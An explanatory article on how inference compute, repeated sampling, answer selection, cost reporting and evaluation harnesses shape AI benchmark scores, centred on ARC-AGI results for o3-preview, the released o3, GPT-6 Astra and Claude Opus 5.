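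Tests built from new research papers report how many problems a model attempted as well as how many it solved, though the problems are less famous. *Beyond Benchmarks* turned results from papers of early 2026 into questions and barred the models from searching the web so that they couldn't look up the papers. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 74% of 103 questions that had a definite final answer, but it wrote Lean proofs for only seven of 41 recent results (17%). *Beyond Benchmarks* also altered 87 recent results to make them false and asked the models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 38% of the time, while many other models did so less than 20% of the time.

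The 17% result dates from May 2026, six months before the Riemann proof, and the two results are compatible. In the May test, a publicly available model worked alone on a modest budget, and some of the problems might have needed thousands of lines of Lean. Alpöge was an expert who knew where to look, and his proof ran to millions of lines.

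## What large inference spending buys

OpenAI spent millions on inference compute for Navier–Stokes, and the same kind of spending raises scores on ordinary benchmarks. A model can use extra compute in one long attempt, which leaves time to explore and fix mistakes, or in many separate attempts. *More compute, more capability*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls these serial and parallel use. With many attempts, the developer also needs a rule for choosing among the answers, such as the vote or the scoring function that raised o1's AIME results.

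### The arithmetic of many samples

Suppose a model solves a certain puzzle in a share *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The probability that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 1%, six samples give a 5.9% chance of at least one correct answer, and 1,024 samples give more than 99.9%.

| Success rate per sample | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
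|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 64% |
| 1% | 5.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 47% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 98% | almost 100% |

A benchmark mixes such puzzles, so its average score rises more slowly than the formula suggests for any one of them. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from a range of models. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of a set of MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. If its success rate had been 0.27% on every problem, 10,000 samples would have solved nearly all of them, so its success rate must have been far lower on many problems.

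Pythia-160M's 57% score overstates how many of these problems it can usefully solve. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so a model that guesses 10,000 times will get some right by luck. But lucky guesses matter less for better models. When Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems, they found sound reasoning in over 90%, even on problems the model rarely got right.

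### Choosing which answer to submit

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. ARC's rules allow two tries at each test grid, so OpenAI had to reduce o3-preview's 1,024 samples to two answers at most. The 87.5% is therefore not a pass@1,024 score, and the table above can't explain it without a way to pick correct answers from the samples.

The simplest way to choose among many samples is voting, which submits the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a puzzle in 40% of its samples, its most common wrong answer in 20%, and various other answers in the rest. Among 1,000 samples, the right answer gets about 400 votes and the runner-up about 200, so voting raises the chance of success from 40% to nearly 100%. But if the model gives the right answer to another puzzle in 10% of samples and the same wrong answer in 30%, voting will almost certainly pick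 the wrong answer, and adding samples makes that more certain. On a benchmark made up equally of these two kinds of puzzle, the model would score 25% with one sample, 50% with a large vote, and nearly 100% on pass@1,000, which counts a puzzle as solved if any of 1,000 samples is right.

ARC allows two tries, so a model that submits its two most common answers also solves the harder puzzle, provided at most one wrong answer gets more than 10% of the votes.

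*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that as samples increase, the accuracy of voting settles at a limit that depends only on how the model distributes its answers. Brown and colleagues saw this plateau with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried three ways of selecting an answer: voting, taking the one that a separate scoring model rated highest, and a mixture of the two. The largest accuracy gain from any of them over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

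Choosing the right answer from many samples is easy when a computer can check each one, as with a proof in Lean. Software is less clear-cut. Brown and colleagues raised a DeepSeek model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of bug-fixing tasks, from 15.9% with one sample per task to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. But they used the benchmark's own tests to find the successful fixes, and a programmer with a new bug would have to write such tests first.

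In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured how much models gain from being told whether an answer is right. They let models submit repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Resubmission added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they weren't. Even the lower figure is inflated, because the researchers gave credit if any of the submissions was right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends labelling a result "oracle-assisted" if the tester retries only because they know the first answer was wrong.

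### What o3-preview's extra samples bought

ARC Prize published these figures for the 100 semi-private puzzles. The costs are its latest estimates.

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra money paid for more attempts of about the same length. Most of them must have run in parallel, because the time per puzzle rose only about elevenfold.

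According to ARC Prize, the second run used 172 times as much computation as the first, or about 7.4 doublings. This raised the score by 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling. With only 100 puzzles, the true gain per doubling could easily be one point or two. The second run cost about $453,000 more, or about $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, describes this as severely diminishing returns.

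The return on the last samples may be even worse than the average. The selection methods that Brown and colleagues tried stopped improving at around 100 samples. If o3-preview's score levelled off there too, nine tenths of the money bought no improvement, but two measurements aren't enough to tell. On the other hand, points are harder to gain near the top of a scale, and the extra samples cut o3-preview's failure rate roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

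ARC Prize had also paid people to solve these puzzles, at roughly $5 per puzzle. o3-preview cost about five times as much with six samples and about 900 times as much with 1,024.

### Why the cost estimates changed

OpenAI had not set a price for o3-preview, so ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by a comparable model's price per token. It changed its choice of comparable model twice.

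| Estimate | Implied price per million tokens | 6 samples, per puzzle | 1,024 samples, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025, at o1-pro's price | about $600 | $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025, at o3-pro's price | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

o1-pro was then OpenAI's most expensive model. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, argued that it was a closer match because of the amount of computation it used, but called it "still a proxy", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The high figure made headlines, such as Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. The estimate that replaced it nine months later is close to the original one.

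ARC Prize's page lists a cost of $66,772 for the six-sample run on the 400 public puzzles, a figure that appears to date from March 2025. At $80 per million tokens, that run's 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900. ARC Prize originally put the cost at $6,677, a tenth of the figure now shown. The costs in the semi-private rows are consistent with their token counts, so they are the ones to use.

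The token counts and the ratio between the two runs stayed the same throughout. This is a good reason to report tokens as well as dollars, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises. Dollar figures can be imprecise even when the price is known. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that cost $38.99 per puzzle on one set and $19.69 on another, probably because many requests to the underlying model failed and the retries added to the bill.

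### Charts with a logarithmic cost axis

Developers usually plot scores against computation on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by the same factor. On such a chart running from $1 to $10,000, o3-preview's two results are a little over half the chart's width apart, and the line between them rises gently. On a linear axis running from $0 to $4,560, the cheaper result would be 0.6% of the way across, and the line from there to the more expensive result would be almost flat.

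Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, warns that many people mistake a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic cost axis for steady progress. Such a line means that costs must grow exponentially to keep the score rising at a constant rate. Ord calls this the typical sign of brute force, although some refined methods also have exponential costs. Brown and colleagues got nearly straight lines between scores of about 20% and 80% just by sampling repeatedly. The shape of o1's curve therefore can't show that o1 does anything cleverer, though Ord guessed that it did.

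Ord's other complaint was that nobody had published results for o1 and o3-preview at the same cost. The cheaper o3-preview run used more than ten times as much computation as o1 at low effort, and the expensive run more than 1,000 times as much. He estimated that costs were falling about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold reduction would take five years. On that view, the 87.5% score showed what would be affordable around 2030, and people were wrong to read it as three months of progress. But prices fell much faster than he expected.

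In April 2025, after ARC Prize had raised its cost estimate tenfold, Ord (2025) argued that o3-preview was barely above the trend for o1 on the revised chart, and that its training on ARC puzzles could explain the small difference. He also calculated that o3-preview had written about 43 million words per puzzle, nearly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, on puzzles that his ten-year-old could solve in about four minutes. The word count still holds, but the argument about the trend depended on o1-pro's price. The current cost estimate puts o3-preview nearly back where it was on the original chart, where Ord thought it looked better than o1 for its cost.

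*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) puts the cost of Jeremy Berman's system at about $29 per puzzle, slightly more than the $26 for the o3-preview run that beat it by 22 points. Berman's system also generated many candidate solutions and kept the best, so heavy sampling alone doesn't explain the gap well. The comparison is imperfect because o3-preview's training included ARC puzzles and its price is a proxy. At o1-pro's price, the o3-preview run would have cost seven times as much as Berman's system.

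### Getting more from the same computation

A model's ability to use extra computation is an advance, even if that computation produces most of the gain. A model that stops improving after one page of working gains nothing more from being allowed 100 pages. ARC Prize argued that nobody could have reached o3-preview's scores by spending more on GPT-4.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. He separately estimated how much better the reasoning model did with the same number of tokens and how much it gained from using more.

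| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The split helps predict costs, since the user pays for the longer reasoning every time. It is less useful for judging how much the model improved. Ord himself points out that the new training taught the model to make productive use of chains of thought up to 30 times as long. The older model had not learned to do this, so the 45 points on the mock AIME required both the training and the extra tokens.

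In more recent tests, newer models gained more from large token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than usual. Raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, or about 3.5 points per doubling. The two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. But the sample was only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 to five million tokens added 11.9 points, or about 1.9 per doubling. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-bench Pro added only 0.3 points, and a much larger increase on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, added almost nothing.

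More computation therefore produces large gains only for certain models on certain tasks, and testers can detect those gains only by running a benchmark at several budgets. A small budget can also hide ability. AISI estimates the longest cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would take. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours to about 14. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

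Ord accepts that the gains are real, but in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) he wrote that they come from exponentially growing inputs and so can't continue forever. Ben West objected there that the value of an answer may grow too, since a task that takes twice as long may be worth more than twice as much. Whether a high cost is justified therefore depends heavily on what the answer is worth. A company might pay millions for a solution to Navier–Stokes, though hardly anyone would pay $4,560 for a coloured grid.

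### Reporting accuracy and cost together

After o3-preview, ARC Prize began requiring every result to include its cost. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, connects the results for one model at different reasoning levels, and leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run. But *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that only nine of 80 papers reported both cost and performance.

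Researchers who report both score and cost often look for the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both. *cua-speedrun* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. On the OSWorld test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both low and medium reasoning effort, but medium effort took 250 seconds per task instead of 127 and cost about twice as much. Reporting only the medium-effort result would make the model look about twice as expensive as it needs to be.

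The best measure of cost depends on whether the user can easily spot and repeat a failed attempt. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, 20 times each. GPT-5.6-sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at $0.127 including the cost of failures, and GPT-6 Astra came eighth. Dividing each model's total cost by the number of tasks it solved all 20 times made GPT-5.4 the cheapest, at $6.80, followed by Astra at $7.45 and then GPT-5.6-sol.

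*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) compares the cost of agents and people using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on software tasks. Ord divided the budget an agent needed by the length of the tasks it could then complete half the time, measured in human working hours. By this measure, the released o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 at the limit of its ability, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. The o3 figures are probably too high, because METR had estimated o3's price from o1's and because the budget is the most an agent may spend on any task, which can be well above what a typical task costs.

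### What a high cost counts against

Cost weakens the 87.5% score much more than the 75.7% score as evidence for the claim about a released product. A developer might sell answers that cost $26 and take about a minute, if customers valued them enough, but not answers that cost $4,560 when a person charges $5.

High spending does not weaken the claim that some system could solve the puzzles if cost were no object. It is also only weak evidence against the claim that the ability carries over to unfamiliar tasks, because a puzzle is just as new to the model on its thousandth attempt as on its first. The model's training on public ARC puzzles is a stronger reason for doubt. Spending does matter for tasks where it is hard to tell a good answer from a bad one. An ARC solver can test a guessed rule on the example pairs before using it, and AISI found that extra computation helps most where an agent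 can check its own work in a similar way. A legal opinion or a business plan comes with no example pairs to test against, so 1,024 drafts might be no more useful than six.

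## One model under different test software

In September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games. The model scored 62.7% in a run that cost about $26,000, and 99.9% in a run that cost about $19,000. Nearly all of the 37-point gain came from the harness, the software around the model. Heavier spending can't explain the gain, because the higher-scoring run cost less.

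### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or selects a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by experiment, then complete a series of levels that combine the game's rules in harder and harder ways. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished.

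The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each completed level, it is:

(human actions / model's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among the testers who completed that level. A model that takes 20 actions where the human figure is 10 scores 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human figure, when finishing the level would earn only 4%. Beating the human figure earns a small bonus, but the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. Private reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can think for any length of time between moves.

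Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a model that matches the human number of actions on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions on those three levels, it scores 10%.

Ordinary people score well below the maximum because unfinished levels count as zero. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

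There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 fully private ones. *Schema* (2026) reports that the public games have 183 levels in total. The public games are easier, and the private ones use mostly different rules. ARC Prize's policy is never to put public-game scores on its official leaderboard, so its official figures for Astra and other companies' models come from the semi-private games.

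### What the harness keeps and discards

A language model has no memory between requests. On each turn, it has only its training and the text the harness sends it. This hardly matters for ARC-AGI-1, where a whole puzzle fits into one request. But in a game with dozens of moves, the harness determines whether the model still has what it learned ten moves ago.

ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and deliberately simple. The model gets no tools and is told little more than that it is playing a game and should win. Its private reasoning does not carry over to the next turn, but its visible reply does, so it can leave notes for itself. When the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part. Each grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the history can hold at most about 40 grids.

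OpenAI looked into this in July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The low score was puzzling because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI staff examined some of the model's attempts at the test and found that it had to work out the game again on every move because the harness had discarded its earlier reasoning.

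OpenAI ran Sol again with two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the history, and compaction summarises a history that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. In one game, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol now solved all six. OpenAI gives only the combined effect of the two settings, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

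### Astra's scores by reasoning effort

ARC Prize has since added a second test condition, the Provider Adapter harness, which uses a developer's own features for managing the history. For OpenAI's models, these are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses on the semi-private games. The costs are for a full run, to the nearest $100:

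| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper because Astra finished games in fewer moves and the harness sent fewer requests. In the adapter, reasoning effort barely changed the score. The four adapter scores differ by less than 1.8 points, which is the value of one of the 55 games.

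Even with reasoning set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. Without reasoning, the adapter had no private reasoning to retain, so most of its advantage in that test presumably came from preserving the history of the game.

With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning but only 17.5% with low reasoning effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do some of that thinking privately and lose it after each move. ARC Prize observed that Astra invented its own shorthand for recording a game's rules and current state, which would be especially useful when only written notes are kept.

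To compare speed and cost more fairly, ARC Prize looked at the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses. On those, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were 3.66 times as fast.

### The rise from 7.8% to 99.9%

Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and acknowledged that The Next Web, which published the article, had printed the comparison too. Readers can still easily make the same mistake, because ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in a single column that doesn't name the harness.

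The figures in circulation also come from different sets of games:

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

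With the standard harness, the semi-private games and maximum effort for both models, Sol scores 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. This like-for-like gain of 55 points, instead of 92, is still very large for two months. It is also more than seven standard errors if one treats the 55 games as a random draw.

The rise from Sol to Astra with OpenAI's settings was probably at least as large. ARC Prize's list has no adapter score for Sol, but Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two settings on the easier public games. It would presumably have done worse on the semi-private games, where Astra scored 99.9%, so the rise would be more than 60 points. Constantin's headline is therefore too strong. The harness added a lot to Astra's score, but Sol, the older model, still scored far below 99.9% with a similar harness.

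The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared scores from different sets of games. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private ones. In the standard harness, Sol scored 1.7 times as much on the public games as on the semi-private ones. If that ratio also held with the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5. This correction is crude, but it is enough to leave unclear which model would score higher on the same games.

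### Claude Opus 5 at 30% and at 100%

Opus 5's official score understates what the model can do in a better harness. NVIDIA connected it to AVO, an agent system the company first used to speed up software for its chips. AVO stores what the model has learned in persistent memory, and a supervising component steers the model towards a new approach when it gets stuck. With AVO, Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the public games in 6,624 actions and scored 100%.

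Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler system with public code. The harness saved every grid to a log file, and Opus 5 wrote 734 small programs over the 25 games to search that log.

The difference between 30% and 100% doesn't measure what these systems contributed, as NVIDIA itself warns for AVO. The 100% score came from different, easier games. The reasoning setting also differed. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a short testing window allowed only a run at high effort. In the standard harness, Astra gained 8 points from high to maximum effort.

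Anyone can also study the public games while building a harness. To show that a perfect score on them can mean little, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA or Strands did this, and NVIDIA says its agent received no description of the games' rules or goals. But developers who keep adjusting a system until it works on 25 known games can tailor it to those games without meaning to.

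ARC Prize tested how well such systems transfer. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised the older Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with and without it. ARC Prize concluded that specially engineered harnesses are not a useful way to measure progress towards AGI, since their gains on familiar games don't reliably carry over to others. But the 97.1% result also shows that a model that scores zero in the standard set-up can sometimes play the same game almost perfectly with a harness.

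The 100% and 99.95% scores are good evidence that systems built on Opus 5 can master these 25 games. Astra's 99.9% is better evidence about performance on unfamiliar games, because ARC Prize ran that test itself, on unpublished games, with settings that OpenAI had not designed for those games.

### Whether every model should get the same harness

The case for a uniform harness is that it keeps human engineering out of the comparison. If each developer uses its own software, a higher score may reflect better engineering rather than a better model. ARC Prize wants to know how a model handles a kind of problem nobody has prepared it for, just as its human testers had to work without tools or instructions.

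But the same harness can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and they run that way in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Removing that reasoning tests the model in a condition that users of those products never encounter. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface, without features that the interface for Claude already had. If it did, the test setup was not the same for every model.

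The Decoder reports that François Chollet responded to OpenAI's July experiment by rejecting harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, while accepting general settings that every paying developer can use. He conceded that this creates a "potential parity issue" between companies, but thought it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now uses its two harnesses to answer different questions and reports their results separately.

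The choice of test software can change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard-harness scores of 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ARC Prize's list has 97.7% for Fable, 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.5% for Argon. These scores must come from the adapter, since the best standard score is Fable's 81.2%. The standard harness clearly separates the three models, but their adapter scores are all too close to the top of the scale for the order to mean much.

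The adapter is the better test of whether a released product can solve such games, provided that customers get the same settings. The standard harness is the right choice for testing whether one model is better than another at keeping useful notes. Either works for measuring progress over time, as long as both models had the same one.

### When the correction raises an estimate

A reader who saw Sol's 7.8% and ignored the harness would have underestimated the model. People usually worry about the opposite error, where favourable software inflates a score.

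Suppose that in July a reader thought there was a 50% chance that Sol could learn unfamiliar games reasonably well. Suppose also that a sound test would produce a score under 10% with probability 0.1 if Sol could do this and 0.9 if it couldn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.1/0.9, so a score of 7.8% would lower the reader's estimate from 50% to 10%.

Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that the harness discards so much that even an able model would have a 90% chance of scoring under 10%. An able model's overall probability of such a score is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The ratio rises to 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and the reader's belief falls only to 36%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's re-run later confirmed that the harness did have this fault.

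Corrections like this are biased as a group, even if each one is right. OpenAI looked for a fault because the score was disappointingly low, and developers have much less reason to investigate a surprisingly high score. The faults they find and publish will therefore mostly be ones that lowered their models' scores. An outside tester can reduce this bias by running both harnesses on every model, whatever its first score.

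## Re-tests of o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC Prize tested the same Astra model twice with different harnesses, but the o3 model changed between its two tests. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and within a week or so ARC Prize had run it on the same 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles it had used to test o3-preview in December. ARC Prize also tested o4-mini, a smaller model released at the same time, and ran both models on ARC-AGI-2, the harder puzzle set it had launched in March.

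| Model | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | 1,024 samples | 87.5% | up to 15–20% (estimate) |
| o3-preview | 6 samples | 75.7% | about 4% (estimate) |
| o3 | medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |
| o3 | low effort | 41% | 1.9% |
| o4-mini | medium effort | 42% | 2.3% |
| o4-mini | low effort | 21% | 1.6% |

The two estimates come from ARC Prize (2025), which based them on puzzles it had carried over from ARC-AGI-1 into the new set.

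At medium effort, o3 scored 53% on the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It returned answers to only 93 of them, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong, but even with all seven right it would have scored 60%. The 53% is 23 points below the score of the cheaper o3-preview run, a gap of more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The released model still beat o1's best score by 18 points and roughly matched Jeremy Berman's purpose-built system, which scored 53.6%.

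News reports made the drop look larger. *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, in The Decoder, compared o3-preview's 76% at "low" compute with the released model's 41% at "low" effort. But "low" meant six samples per puzzle in December and a short reasoning time in April, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

### What had changed since December

OpenAI told ARC Prize about several differences:

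- The released o3 is smaller and has a different architecture, according to The Decoder.
- It accepts images, while o3-preview worked only with text.
- OpenAI does not offer customers as much computation per answer as o3-preview had.
- OpenAI tuned the released model for chat and other product uses.
- OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. It did not train the released o3 directly on ARC puzzles, though the model probably saw some anyway because they are all over the internet.

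All of this changed at once, so nobody can tell from the two scores how much each change mattered. The ARC training might account for 20 of the 23 points and everything else for three, or the reverse. Some changes may have raised the score, in which case the others lowered it by more than 23 points. To isolate the effect of the ARC training, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the puzzles, then test both versions with the same number of samples.

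The December score is still valid after the April re-tests. ARC Prize ran the December test itself, on unpublished puzzles, and o3-preview solved about three quarters of them. A smaller model with less computation would probably have scored lower even if ARC training had added nothing to o3-preview's score, so the drop is only weak evidence that the training had inflated it. But 53% was a much better guide to what a released product could do than 75.7% or 87.5%.

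### How much the ARC training mattered

The ARC training covered about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize's April report puts it at 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could include the public evaluation puzzles, but its December note specifies the training set. The rules allow training on these puzzles. ARC Prize compares working on the training puzzles to learning the symbols of school mathematics, and working on the evaluation puzzles to using those symbols to solve equations.

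During the livestream, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the impression that the company had done no special work on ARC. An OpenAI employee later said that the model was "fully general", that ARC puzzles made up a tiny fraction of its training data, and that OpenAI had not fine-tuned the final version further on ARC or any other particular domain. Chollet added that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated artificial ARC puzzles for training.

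If this account is right, there was no separate ARC version of o3-preview. But a model can still learn the format and the most common kinds of rule from a tiny fraction of its training data, so we can't tell from the account how many points the puzzles added.

That would take a test of o3-preview without the ARC training. ARC Prize said in December that it had not run this test, and its April report doesn't include one. Outsiders can't run it because OpenAI released a different model.

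The released o3 is the closest substitute for o3-preview without the ARC training. If o3-preview's greater size and computation could only have helped, it would have scored at least as high as the released o3, about 53%, without that training. The training therefore added at most about 23 points to the 75.7%. This limit is rough because the released model had probably seen some ARC material and OpenAI had four more months to improve it.

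One forum comment, *Worse performance was due to using a worse/less adapted agency scaffold*, calls it suspicious that the released model had no ARC training, since a company can't easily make a model forget what it has learned. But if the released o3 is a smaller model with a different architecture, OpenAI could have trained it separately without the ARC puzzles.

### The incomplete high-effort run

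ARC Prize also tried the released o3 at high effort, but the model often timed out or failed to respond. It answered only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30 puzzles. Its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from about 30%, if it had failed the other 63, to about 93%, if it had solved them. The test therefore doesn't show whether the released o3 would have matched o3-preview's 87.5%.

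The 82% isn't a fair estimate for the whole set because the 37 puzzles weren't a random selection. ARC Prize found that answers that came back sooner were more often right, and that weaker settings tended to fail on the puzzles that never got an answer. Those puzzles were therefore harder on average.

o4-mini's results show how misleading this can be. At high effort it answered only 29 puzzles, with 89% accuracy, which would make it better than o3. At low and medium effort, where nearly all the answers came back, it was clearly worse.

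The medium-effort run roughly indicates what high effort would have scored if it had answered every puzzle. On puzzles that both settings completed, high effort often used more tokens to reach the same answer. If medium effort solved the same 30 puzzles as high effort, it must also have solved 23 of the 63 that high effort never answered, or 37%. If high effort had done equally well on those 63, it would also have scored 53%. To match o3-preview's 75.7%, it would have needed to solve about 72% of them. More reasoning might have helped on hard puzzles, but probably not that much.

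On ARC-AGI-2, o3 at high effort answered 15 of 120 puzzles and got about one right. ARC Prize left all the high-effort results off its leaderboard and asked people not to report them as scores.

### Chollet's reading

In December, Chollet argued that earlier language models worked by retrieving a stored routine that fitted the prompt and applying it. On this view, they failed at ARC because each puzzle needs a new routine. He thought o3-preview could build a new routine from parts it already had, and that this, rather than brute computing power, was the breakthrough.

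He also expected the new system to be limited because its routines were in ordinary language, so it could not run them like a computer program to see whether they worked. Another model had to evaluate them, and might do so badly on unfamiliar material. In the same post, ARC Prize said early results suggested o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with heavy computation, while a smart person would score over 95%.

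The released o3's 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2 fits that forecast but hardly tests it, because the forecast was for a stronger model using far more computation. Such a low score is also a poor basis for comparing models. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, generally treat scores below 5% as noise. They list o3-mini at 3.0%, about the same as o3, although o3-mini scored only 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

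The near-zero score counts against the claim that o3's ability carried over to unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles often combine several rules or change a rule according to context. At least two people solved each puzzle within two tries, and the average human score was 60%. o3 dropped from 53% on ARC-AGI-1 to 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which would not have happened if it could work out any new rule a person can.

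However, ARC Prize designed some of the new puzzles after studying where reasoning models fail. It also removed puzzles that entrants in a 2020 competition had solved, mostly by brute-force search. Fresh puzzles chosen without regard to how hard they are for machines would probably have produced a smaller drop.

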